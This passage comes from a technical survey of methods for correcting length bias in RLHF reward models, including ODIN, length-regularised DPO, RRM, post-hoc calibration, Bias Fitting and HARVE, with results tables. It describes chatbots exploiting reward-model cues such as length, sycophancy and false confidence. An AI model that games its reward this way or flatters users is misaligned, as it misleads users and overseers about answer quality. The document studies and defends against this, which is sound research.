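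Later results show that RLHF can still inflate answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's own method raised the model's score on that benchmark, which is judged by an LLM, from 77.2 to 92.8 while leaving the average length almost unchanged at 1,178 tokens.

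Reward models have changed more. *PIKA* had a reward model choose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model chose the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and reward was 0.31. According to *One Bias After Another*, several recent reward models penalise verbose correct answers, after training on data curated to remove the preference for length. The percentages in Singhal and colleagues' study describe reward models from 2023, and a developer can no longer assume that a new one favours longer answers.

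### A second network that absorbs length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, train two networks together and then throw one away. They call this a *product of experts*, because the combined score is proportional to the product of the two networks' scores:

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_{\text{main}}(x,y)\cdot r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)$$

Both experts receive the prompt and the answer. The main expert is a 7-billion-parameter language model. The bias expert has only 560 million parameters and a higher learning rate, because small networks that learn quickly tend to pick up simple patterns. Random noise added to the bias expert's representation of each word blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact.

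Training applies the usual pairwise loss to the combined score, $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Multiplying two scores adds their logarithms, so either expert can account for the rater's choice. In a simplified version where the experts' log-odds add up, suppose the bias expert favours the chosen answer by 2 because it is longer. The combined model then predicts the choice with 88% confidence before the main expert contributes anything. This pair has a weight of 0.12 in training the main expert, compared with 0.50 for a pair on which the bias expert is neutral, so the main expert learns mostly from choices that length doesn't explain.

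Once training ends, the researchers discard the bias expert, and PPO uses the main expert's score alone.

The method removed only part of the correlation between reward and length. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models based on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for those based on LLaMA. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias.

A chatbot trained with the main expert wrote answers averaging 586 in length (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens), compared with 689 for ordinary PPO and 513 before PPO. With ties counted as half a win, it beat ordinary PPO in 57.5% of comparisons judged by human annotators and 59.6% of those judged by GPT-4. Its answers were shorter, so any preference for length among the judges would have counted against it. Shen and colleagues did not measure correctness.

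Five reward models also scored the chatbots, but these scores are hard to trust. On one of the two test sets, four of the five gave a higher average score to a chatbot trained on the bias expert alone than to the one trained on the main expert.

The weakness of this design is that its loss has no term for length. The bias expert can learn any easy pattern, including a useful one such as whether the answer is on topic, which weakens the training signal for the main expert to learn it. The only safeguards are noise and the bias expert's small size. In a test with BLOOMZ models of 7.1 billion parameters, the bias expert predicted 66.7% of human choices, nearly as many as the main expert's 67.5%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in only 58% of pairs in a related test set, so a bias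 expert with 7.1 billion parameters probably learned much more than length. With 560 million parameters, the bias expert's accuracy was 56.4%, which length alone could explain.

### One network with two outputs

*ODIN* (2024) names length explicitly in its loss. Its reward model is a single language model with two output heads, each a simple weighted sum of the network's internal features. One head produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. Training minimises three terms:

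$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r^Q_w + r^L_w - r^Q_l - r^L_l\big)}_{\text{ranking}} \;+\; \lambda_L\underbrace{\big(|\rho(r^Q,\text{len})| - \rho(r^L,\text{len})\big)}_{\text{correlation}} \;+\; \lambda_O\underbrace{|W_Q W_L^\top|}_{\text{orthogonality}}$$

The ranking term applies the ordinary pairwise loss to the sum of the two heads, training them to predict the rater's choice together. The correlation term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. ODIN computes these correlations separately for chosen and rejected answers. The orthogonality term pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards being orthogonal, so that the heads draw on different features.

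Setting all the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy the last two terms, since a constant score can't vary with length. ODIN prevents this by normalising the weights. Before reinforcement learning, it drops the length head and keeps only $r^Q$.

ODIN was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. In the test set, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs.

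| Reward model | Agreement with people, all pairs | Pairs where people chose the longer answer | Pairs where people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while agreement fell by less than one point. However, the last two columns suggest that the length bias was only partly removed. If ties are negligible, the quality head picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people.

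A score can have no correlation with length overall and still be higher for the longer answer to every prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with scores of 1.0 and 2.0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with scores of 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer scores higher for both prompts. The ranking loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the comparisons between its answers unchanged. *One Bias After Another* makes the general point that corrections tuned on statistics pooled across prompts may not carry over to choosing among answers to one prompt, which reinforcement learning also depends on.

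The ODIN team trained many versions of the chatbot Vicuna-7B and had GPT-4 compare their answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the original model's answers. They then looked for the best result at each average length. Above 210 tokens, ODIN's best versions scored higher than versions trained with an ordinary reward model, even though those versions had more tuning and a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers in comparisons between chatbots of similar average length, although the rating guidelines asked them to value brevity.

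ODIN's team also used tests with known answers. The table covers chatbots whose answers averaged 260 tokens.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 49.81 | 49.96 | 49.87 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 36.92 | 37.55 | 37.10 |
| DROP (reading) | 29.02 | 28.27 | 28.94 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 32.68 | 33.66 | 34.63 |

The two reward models differ by less than one point in every comparison, and each leads in some. ODIN leads on TruthfulQA at all three lengths tested, which is mildly encouraging. These tests show that training did little damage to the chatbot's existing abilities, but they don't measure whether its answers to the 300 open-ended prompts were correct.

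### A length term in direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) needs no separate reward model, so a developer who uses it can't discard an expert or a head. It starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the chatbot before preference training. If $\pi(y|x)$ is the chatbot's probability of writing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the best possible chatbot is

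$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It writes high-reward answers more often than the reference model does. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds it back, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels. The difference is then

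$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

DPO trains the chatbot directly on the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$. In effect, the chatbot is its own reward model, and the reward for an answer is how much more likely that answer has become.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, change the goal to a high value of $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is the price of a token. The best chatbot now has $e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$ in place of $e^{r/\beta}$, so solving for the reward leaves an extra $\alpha|y|$:

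$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

Subtracting the two rewards gives the new loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

Despite its plus sign, the length term discourages long answers. When a rater chooses the longer answer, the term accounts for part of that choice and leaves less for the chatbot to learn. Each pair's weight in training is one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. At the start of training, $m$ is zero and standard DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 1 and the weight falls to 0.27; if the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The chatbot therefore learns most from cases where people preferred the shorter answer. The term appears only in the loss, so nothing needs to be discarded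 after training.

Park and colleagues tested the method on a 2.8-billion-parameter model with a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset. The preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet standard DPO produced answers about twice as long. The length term brought them much closer to their original length. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

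In the main result, which compares models with similar average answer lengths, the length-regularised models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than the standard models. However, the standard models needed a much higher $\beta$ to keep their answers that short, which also limited everything else they could learn. The comparison still shows that adding a length term is a better way to keep answers short than holding the model closer to the reference model. Park and colleagues did not measure correctness.

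Over two passes through the dialogue data, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as at the start. After that, its answers grew longer and the model moved further from the reference model, but its win rate did not improve. The regularised model kept improving and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO and answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO learns length first and then fails to pick up subtler preferences.

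The correction is least reliable on answers unlike the training data. On the original pairs, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, and a strong length term could make the correlation negative. But on answers that the trained chatbots wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward, even with the length term in the loss.

Part of the problem is that DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If training makes every token slightly more likely, an answer of 200 tokens gains twice as much as one of 100. SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that Zhao and colleagues describe, uses no reference model and divides the log-probability by length:

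$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x)$$

A reward model that scores quality apart from length gives longer answers no extra reward just for having more tokens, so no one has to set a penalty per token. But if the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, the chatbot can still learn to write long ones. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood of a long answer is calculated, and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter.

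### Why zero correlation asks for too much

ODIN's goal is a quality score that is uncorrelated with length. This is stricter than removing bias towards length, because good answers may need to be longer. *One Bias After Another* requires only that length not affect the scores of equally correct answers.

Removing the correlation between reward and length can make an accurate reward model penalise thorough answers. In a hypothetical dataset, half the answers are right. The right answers average 300 tokens and the wrong ones 200, and lengths in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. A perfect reward model that gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would produce scores that correlate with length at 0.71, even though length doesn't affect them. Subtracting 0.005 per token removes the correlation, but a wrong answer then outscores a right one whenever the right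 one is more than 200 tokens longer, which happens in about 8% of right-wrong pairs.

A positive correlation between reward and length is not evidence of bias on its own. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 on the test set RM-Bench, the lowest of the methods it compares. Some of that correlation could be bias and some could reflect a true difference in quality, and separating the two requires answers that have been checked for quality.

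The same ambiguity affects the common practice of reporting results separately for test pairs where the chosen answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. Zhao and colleagues point out that a reward model that always preferred the longer answer would score 100% on pairs where people chose the longer one. They interpret lower agreement on those pairs, together with higher agreement on the others, as a sign that their own model has stopped relying on length. But people chose some of those longer answers because they were better. An excellent reward model would agree with those choices, so lower agreement on the longer-answer pairs isn't in itself an improvement.

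### Curves instead of straight lines

ODIN and the length term of Park and colleagues assume that each extra token has the same effect. Zhao and colleagues instead let a small network learn how the bias varies with length. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting for length. The small network then learns to predict an answer's reward from its length alone. Finally, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. The small network updates its prediction, and the reward model learns to fit people's choices while reducing its correlation with that prediction.

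The fitted curve rises almost linearly for short answers, flattens for longer ones, and sometimes slopes slightly downward for the longest. The French arena votes follow a similar pattern. A linear correction would penalise very long answers too heavily, as Arena's length term can.

Zhao and colleagues found a better length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and less verbose answers, with slightly lower overall agreement with people's choices. Neither win rate nor verbosity measures correctness. Their method uses a curve to model how reward varies with length, but it still aims for zero correlation between the two, so it can remove useful information, as ODIN can.

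### A test on mathematics problems

*CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to *process reward models*, which score each step of a mathematical solution. When a language model reworded steps at greater length without changing their logic, the reward models gave the longer versions higher scores.

CoLD borrows from both earlier designs. A second network receives a noisy version of each step, like Shen and colleagues' bias expert. Training pushes the main score $r$ away from any correlation with step length and the second network's output $b$ towards one, much as ODIN does with its two heads. The combined score also has to predict labels that record whether each step is correct. In use, the corrected score is

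$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\text{len}$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the correction and $\alpha$ is again a price per token.

In the evaluation, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, the process reward model selected one, and the researchers checked whether it was correct. They also applied several older corrections. The table gives average accuracy on two problem sets, MATH500 and GSM-Plus, for three models that wrote the solutions.

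| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Length penalty | 58.2% | 48.4% | 44.7% |
| Product of experts | 59.2% | 46.3% | 43.9% |
| Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation | 57.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| CoLD | 61.5% | 49.3% | 45.9% |

Product of experts had won comparisons between chatbots, but it improved accuracy on only one set of solutions and lowered it on the other two. CoLD improved accuracy on all three, by 1.1 to 3.6 points. With Llama-3-70B, the solutions it selected were also about 40% shorter. A plain length penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so little of CoLD's gain can come from shorter solutions being right more often.

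The older corrections were at some disadvantage because they were built for chatbots rather than for mathematical steps. CoLD also had the advantage of training on correctness labels, whereas an ordinary reward model has only people's preferences. CoLD's success is good evidence that removing a length bias can improve accuracy when such labels are available, but it is weaker evidence about reward models for open-ended chat.

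### Letting the prompt decide

The length penalty per token should depend on the request, because a tax guide needs a longer answer than the name of a capital city. Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, from a 2025 paper by Bu and colleagues, adds a component that, according to Zhao and colleagues, analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. In the CoLD comparison, it lowered average accuracy in all three cases and selected longer solutions than no correction did. But every prompt in that comparison was a mathematics problem, so the method had little variation in the kind of request to adjust for.

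Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers allows a cleaner solution. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a reward that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\cdot\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(y) - \text{mean}(x)}{\text{std}(x)}\right)\right)$$

Here $\text{mean}(x)$ and $\text{std}(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length scores 0.80, one a standard deviation longer scores 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.89. A 3,000-token solution to a hard problem where correct solutions average 3,000 tokens is penalized no more than a 100-token solution to a problem where they average 100.

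Wrong answers earn zero reward and correct ones always earn more, even with $\alpha = 1$, so length can never lift a wrong answer above a correct one. The target in *One Bias After Another* is meant to prevent the same problem, but this reward doesn't meet that target because it is designed to favour the shorter of two correct answers.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies a similar reward only to easy problems. On 200 validation problems, this made the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model significantly shorter, with almost the same accuracy. Both rewards require a way to check the answer, and there is no such check for most of what people ask a chatbot. Using a rater's vote instead would bring back the preference for length.

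### When the pressure moves to another cue

Penalizing length can lead a chatbot to exploit something else. *Reward Bias Substitution* demonstrates this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained by GRPO. The researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions answered in the model's own words. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes.

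Some of the extra confidence may come from brevity itself, since hedges like "I'm not certain, but" take up tokens. The lower accuracy is harder to explain that way. Accuracy fell even though the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change at all, so ODIN's steady MMLU score is weak evidence that its chatbots' written answers stayed accurate.

The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that goes too far or shifts the bias to another cue. This holds even if someone knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because the damage appears only in the new answers that the chatbot learns to write. Park and colleagues, for example, found little sign of length bias on the original pairs but a strong sign of it on the chatbots' own answers.

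The paper reviews 30 published methods and finds that none has enough reported evidence to establish that it removed a bias. It recommends that researchers use the corrected reward to train a model, or to select among a model's answers, and that they do this with at least two different starting models. They should then measure changes in length, confidence and flattery, and check whether the answers are correct.

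## Correcting the training pairs or the finished reward score

A developer can also keep the reward model's design and change either its training pairs or the scores it returns. Extra training pairs can make length and formatting less useful for predicting which answer won. Adjusting finished scores takes less compute, since it needs no retraining.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the influences on a rater's choice into a *contextual signal*, which is how well an answer meets the needs of its prompt, and *artifacts*, which depend on the answers alone, such as length, bold text and stock openings like "Sure, here is the response:". In ordinary preference data, both answers are on topic, so a reward model can do well without using the prompt. For example, if the chosen answer is longer in 80% of pairs, always picking the longer answer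 gives 80% accuracy.

Their method adds pairs that contain answers written for other prompts. For the prompt "Is 91 prime?", the labels would work like this:

| First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "No, 91 is 7 times 13." | A long, friendly reply that calls 91 prime | Whichever the rater chose |
| "No, 91 is 7 times 13." | A long guide to baking bread, with bold headings | First answer wins |
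| The guide to baking bread | "Canberra." | Tie |

The bread guide loses here, even though it may win under its own prompt. Long and heavily formatted answers therefore appear among the losers about as often as among the winners across the dataset, and nobody has to list the artifacts in advance.

Shuffling the dataset twice gives each prompt four answers written for other prompts. Pairing them with the prompt's own two answers makes eight new pairs, and pairing them with each other makes six more. Most of these 14 pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn much from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of all the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

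Gemma-2-9b-it was trained with and without the added pairs, and both versions were tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model identifies the better of two answers.

| RewardBench subset | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The decline on reasoning matters most for correctness, because this subset covers mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect those subjects less, which could explain why the error rate didn't fall, but not why it rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. The added pairs may be partly responsible. They make up about 70% of the new training set, and a model can label all of them by checking the topic alone, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem.

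A reward model could also fit the borrowed pairs by learning to reject off-topic answers, while still favouring the longer answer whenever both are on topic. No borrowed pair contradicts that rule. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their training data removes the influence of artifacts, but the proof relies on an independence that holds only in the borrowed pairs. The original pairs, in which about 60% of the chosen answers are longer, remain in the data.

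The added pairs weakened a planted cue. Liu and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen answers, then trained an RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. Each model picked the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the same phrase. The RRM picked those answers less often. This is good evidence that the method can handle a cue nobody listed, though a fixed opening phrase is an easy case.

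Flattery is harder to correct because it depends on the prompt. "You're right that 91 is prime" makes sense only as a reply to someone who said so, and the borrowed pairs can't teach the reward model that such agreement is uninformative. They also don't teach it that 91 is composite. Liu and colleagues assume that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt, so the long reply that calls 91 prime beats the bread guide, just as the correct reply does.

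The chatbot results depend heavily on which win rate is used. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to label answers for DPO. With RRM's labels, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, while the raw win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%. The answers were 29% shorter, and length control raises the score of shorter answers, which explains most of the difference between the two gains. ODIN's quality score led to still shorter answers, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.3% and a raw win rate of 37.1%. Removing the tied pairs from RRM's training changed little. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which develops a different method, also finds RRM's borrowed answers effective.

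### Rewriting one feature at a time

If a developer already suspects a particular cue, a language model can write pairs that isolate it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, so GPT-4o's other habits should appear in both.

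Their sample pairs answer a question about the health benefits of exercise:

| Feature | Version without it | Version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A sentence naming better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood | The same three benefits, numbered |
| Length | A sentence on heart health, muscles and stress | A sentence that adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol |
| Jargon | "Healthy blood pressure and body weight" | "Hemodynamic homeostasis" and "BMI normalization" |
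| Sycophancy | Research shows that exercise has multiple benefits | Praise for the user's "insightful question", with no mention of research |
| Vagueness | Less visceral fat, hence less inflammation and a lower risk of diabetes | Help with weight, health and well-being |

Only the structure pair keeps the content fixed. The longer answer contains claims that the shorter one lacks, although the instruction was to change only the length, so a reward model that picks the longer answer may be responding to the extra detail. The vague answer has lost its most useful facts, so preferring the specific one is also a judgment about content.

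For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required knowledge of language technology. They then compared the human choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same public dataset.

The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The training data favored jargon only slightly. When just one of two answers contained it, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. As with length in the study by Singhal and colleagues, a small imbalance in the data seems to have become a stronger preference in the reward model. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

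To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and kept the label the same. For the question about 91, the correct reply might stay plain while GPT-4o adds a paragraph of number-theory jargon to the reply that calls 91 prime. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs mixed in.

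| Feature | Change in how often reward models pick the version with it, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Retraining clearly brought the reward models closer to people's preferences on jargon and vagueness. On length, the retrained models picked the longer answer much less often, but their disagreement with people barely changed. A reward model can choose longer answers about as often as people do and still disagree with them about which questions call for one.

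Disagreement on structure and sycophancy may have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the original reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did and sycophantic ones less often. The new pairs encourage overcorrection because GPT-4o always adds the feature to the losing answer, so the reward model learns to penalise it. Adding the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would teach the model that it makes no difference.

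Average RewardBench scores stayed essentially the same, though Bharadwaj and colleagues call this a coarse check. Their main measure is what most people preferred, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. For sycophancy, matching human preferences may not be the right goal. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more errors, so a reward model that scores flattery lower than people do could be more accurate.

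### Listing what should count

Any list of cues that shouldn't matter may miss one. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead uses a *causal rubric*, which starts from the qualities that should determine the score. For the question about 91, a rubric might require the right verdict and a valid factorisation. Changing "7 times 13" to "7 times 12" should then lower the score, but changing only the tone or layout should not.

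A rubric could protect against cues that nobody has named, because the reward model should learn to ignore anything the rubric omits. But if the rubric's author forgets a quality that matters, such as a warning in a medical answer, the reward model would learn to ignore that too. Someone still has to verify that each edit changed only what it was supposed to. A language model also can't reliably write a training pair about whether 91 is prime if it doesn't know the answer.

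### Subtracting the average score at each length

Retraining isn't possible for someone who uses a commercial model as a judge. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three such judges preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores after a reward model has assigned them. They assume that each score is a sum:

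$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\text{len}(x))$$

Here $r^*$ is the part of the score that reflects quality, and $b$ is a bias that depends only on the answer's length. The method assumes that quality doesn't rise or fall with length on average. The average score at each length then equals $b$ plus a constant, which cancels when two answers are compared. Estimating $b$ this way requires only a large batch of scored answers, not the verdicts needed for the regression behind length-controlled win rates.

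They estimate the average with *locally weighted regression*, which fits a separate straight line around each length and gives more weight to answers close to that length. Suppose scores average 1.4 among answers of 1,000 characters, 2.0 at 1,500 and 2.2 at 2,000, and the weights for estimating the value at 1,500 are ½, 1 and ½. Because the weights are symmetrical around 1,500, the line's height there is the weighted average, (0.7 + 2.0 + 1.1)/2 = 1.9. The full method repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, so that a few extreme scores don't distort the curve.

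Now take two questions with two answers each, and suppose the same curve gives 0.8 at 500 characters.

| Answer | Characters | Raw score | Average at that length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, right | 500 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Question 1, wrong | 1,500 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Question 2, right | 1,500 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Question 2, wrong | 500 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The correction takes 1.1 points from the longer answer's lead in both cases. This puts the right answer ahead on the first question but the wrong one ahead on the second, where the right answer needed to be longer. As with the regressions on votes, the curve will include part of the value of being right if right answers tend to be longer.

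Huang and colleagues report that their correction raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Models with a strong length bias improved most, while those with a weak one barely changed. Correcting eight reward models also brought their rankings of 184 language models closer to those of GPT-4 and human voters. DPO with the corrected scores raised length-controlled win rates in all four combinations of chatbot and reward model they tried. The method corrects 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor, and it can also correct for other measurable features, such as Markdown formatting.

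It did much worse on mathematics problems with checkable answers. When Zheng and colleagues tested CoLD, they also applied Huang and colleagues' regression to the same step-scoring reward model. The accuracy of the selected solutions fell for all three models that wrote them: from 57.9% to 54.3% for Llama-3-70B, from 48.2% to 41.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 44.8% to 37.1% for MuggleMath-13B. (The published average for Llama is 47.2%, but the two results it summarises average 54.3%.)

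One possible reason is that quality does vary with length here. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often contain no valid reasoning. But the regression didn't consistently lead to shorter selections either, and for MuggleMath they became longer. The regression may transfer badly to this setting, where a solution's score is that of its worst step and a small error in the correction can change which solution is selected.

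### Why a straight line corrects badly

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Suppose the true length bias rises steadily to 1.0 at 100 tokens and then stays flat, and a developer subtracts 0.004 per token. Between answers of 20 and 100 tokens, the bias favors the longer one by 0.8, and the penalty removes only 0.32 of that. Between answers of 100 and 400 tokens, the bias favors neither, but the penalty lowers the longer one's score by 1.2 relative to the shorter one's. A smaller penalty would reduce the second error but increase the first.

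In *Bias Fitting*, Zhao and colleagues learn a curve of roughly this shape that bends at about 100 tokens. They count Huang and colleagues among the researchers who assume a linear relation, which is a little unfair because many short lines fitted at different lengths can trace a curve. The more important difference is that Zhao and colleagues use their curve to retrain the reward model instead of subtracting it from finished scores.

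The retraining loss adds the correlation between the reward and the curve's prediction to the usual pairwise loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r,\hat r)\big|$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward predicted from length alone, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch. The table gives agreement with people's choices on a test set from Anthropic's dialogue data.

| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer answer | People chose the shorter answer |
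|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bias Fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bias Fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The curve reduced the gap between the last two columns much more than the straight-line penalty did, with little or no loss in overall agreement. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the ordinary Gemma reward model agreed with them slightly less often than chance, and Bias Fitting raised that agreement by almost 19 points.

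GPT-4 also preferred the resulting chatbots. After DPO, the Qwen chatbot's length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2% and its raw win rate from 61.7% to 67.3%, while its average answer shrank from 254 tokens to 174. The rise in the raw rate is more persuasive than the rise in the length-controlled rate, because a judge that likes long answers would have marked the shorter ones down. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the share of prompts the chatbot handled correctly rose only from 17.4% to 19.0%.

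These results don't show whether the learned curve contains only bias. It could also be steep below 100 tokens because very short answers leave out something the user needed. In their limitations section, Zhao and colleagues question whether people's preferences should be entirely independent of length. Fitting the relationship more accurately doesn't solve the problem, since a more flexible curve can absorb more of the quality that varies with length.

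### Editing the output layer

*HARVE* (2026) also changes a finished reward model without retraining it, but doesn't need a formula for each cue. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a list of internal features $h$ by a list of weights $w$. HARVE takes a small set of matched good and "hacked" answers, where a hacked answer exploits a weakness in the reward model. From these, it finds the directions in the feature space that go with hacking, then removes the part of $w$ that points along them:

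$$w' = w - Pw$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the component of $w$ in those directions. For example, if one of those directions responds to false confidence, the edited score no longer changes with it.

The paper reports that its edit improved resistance to hacking more than fine-tuning did across eight reward models, while preserving general performance. Its test has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns of hacking. Its analysis suggests that several internal directions together describe hacking better than isolated surface cues do. If so, correcting for length alone will miss much of the problem. However, the edit depends on the examples and can miss a pattern that uses other directions. It can also remove useful information if good answers rely on the same features as hacked ones.

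### CoLD and the accuracy of mathematical solutions

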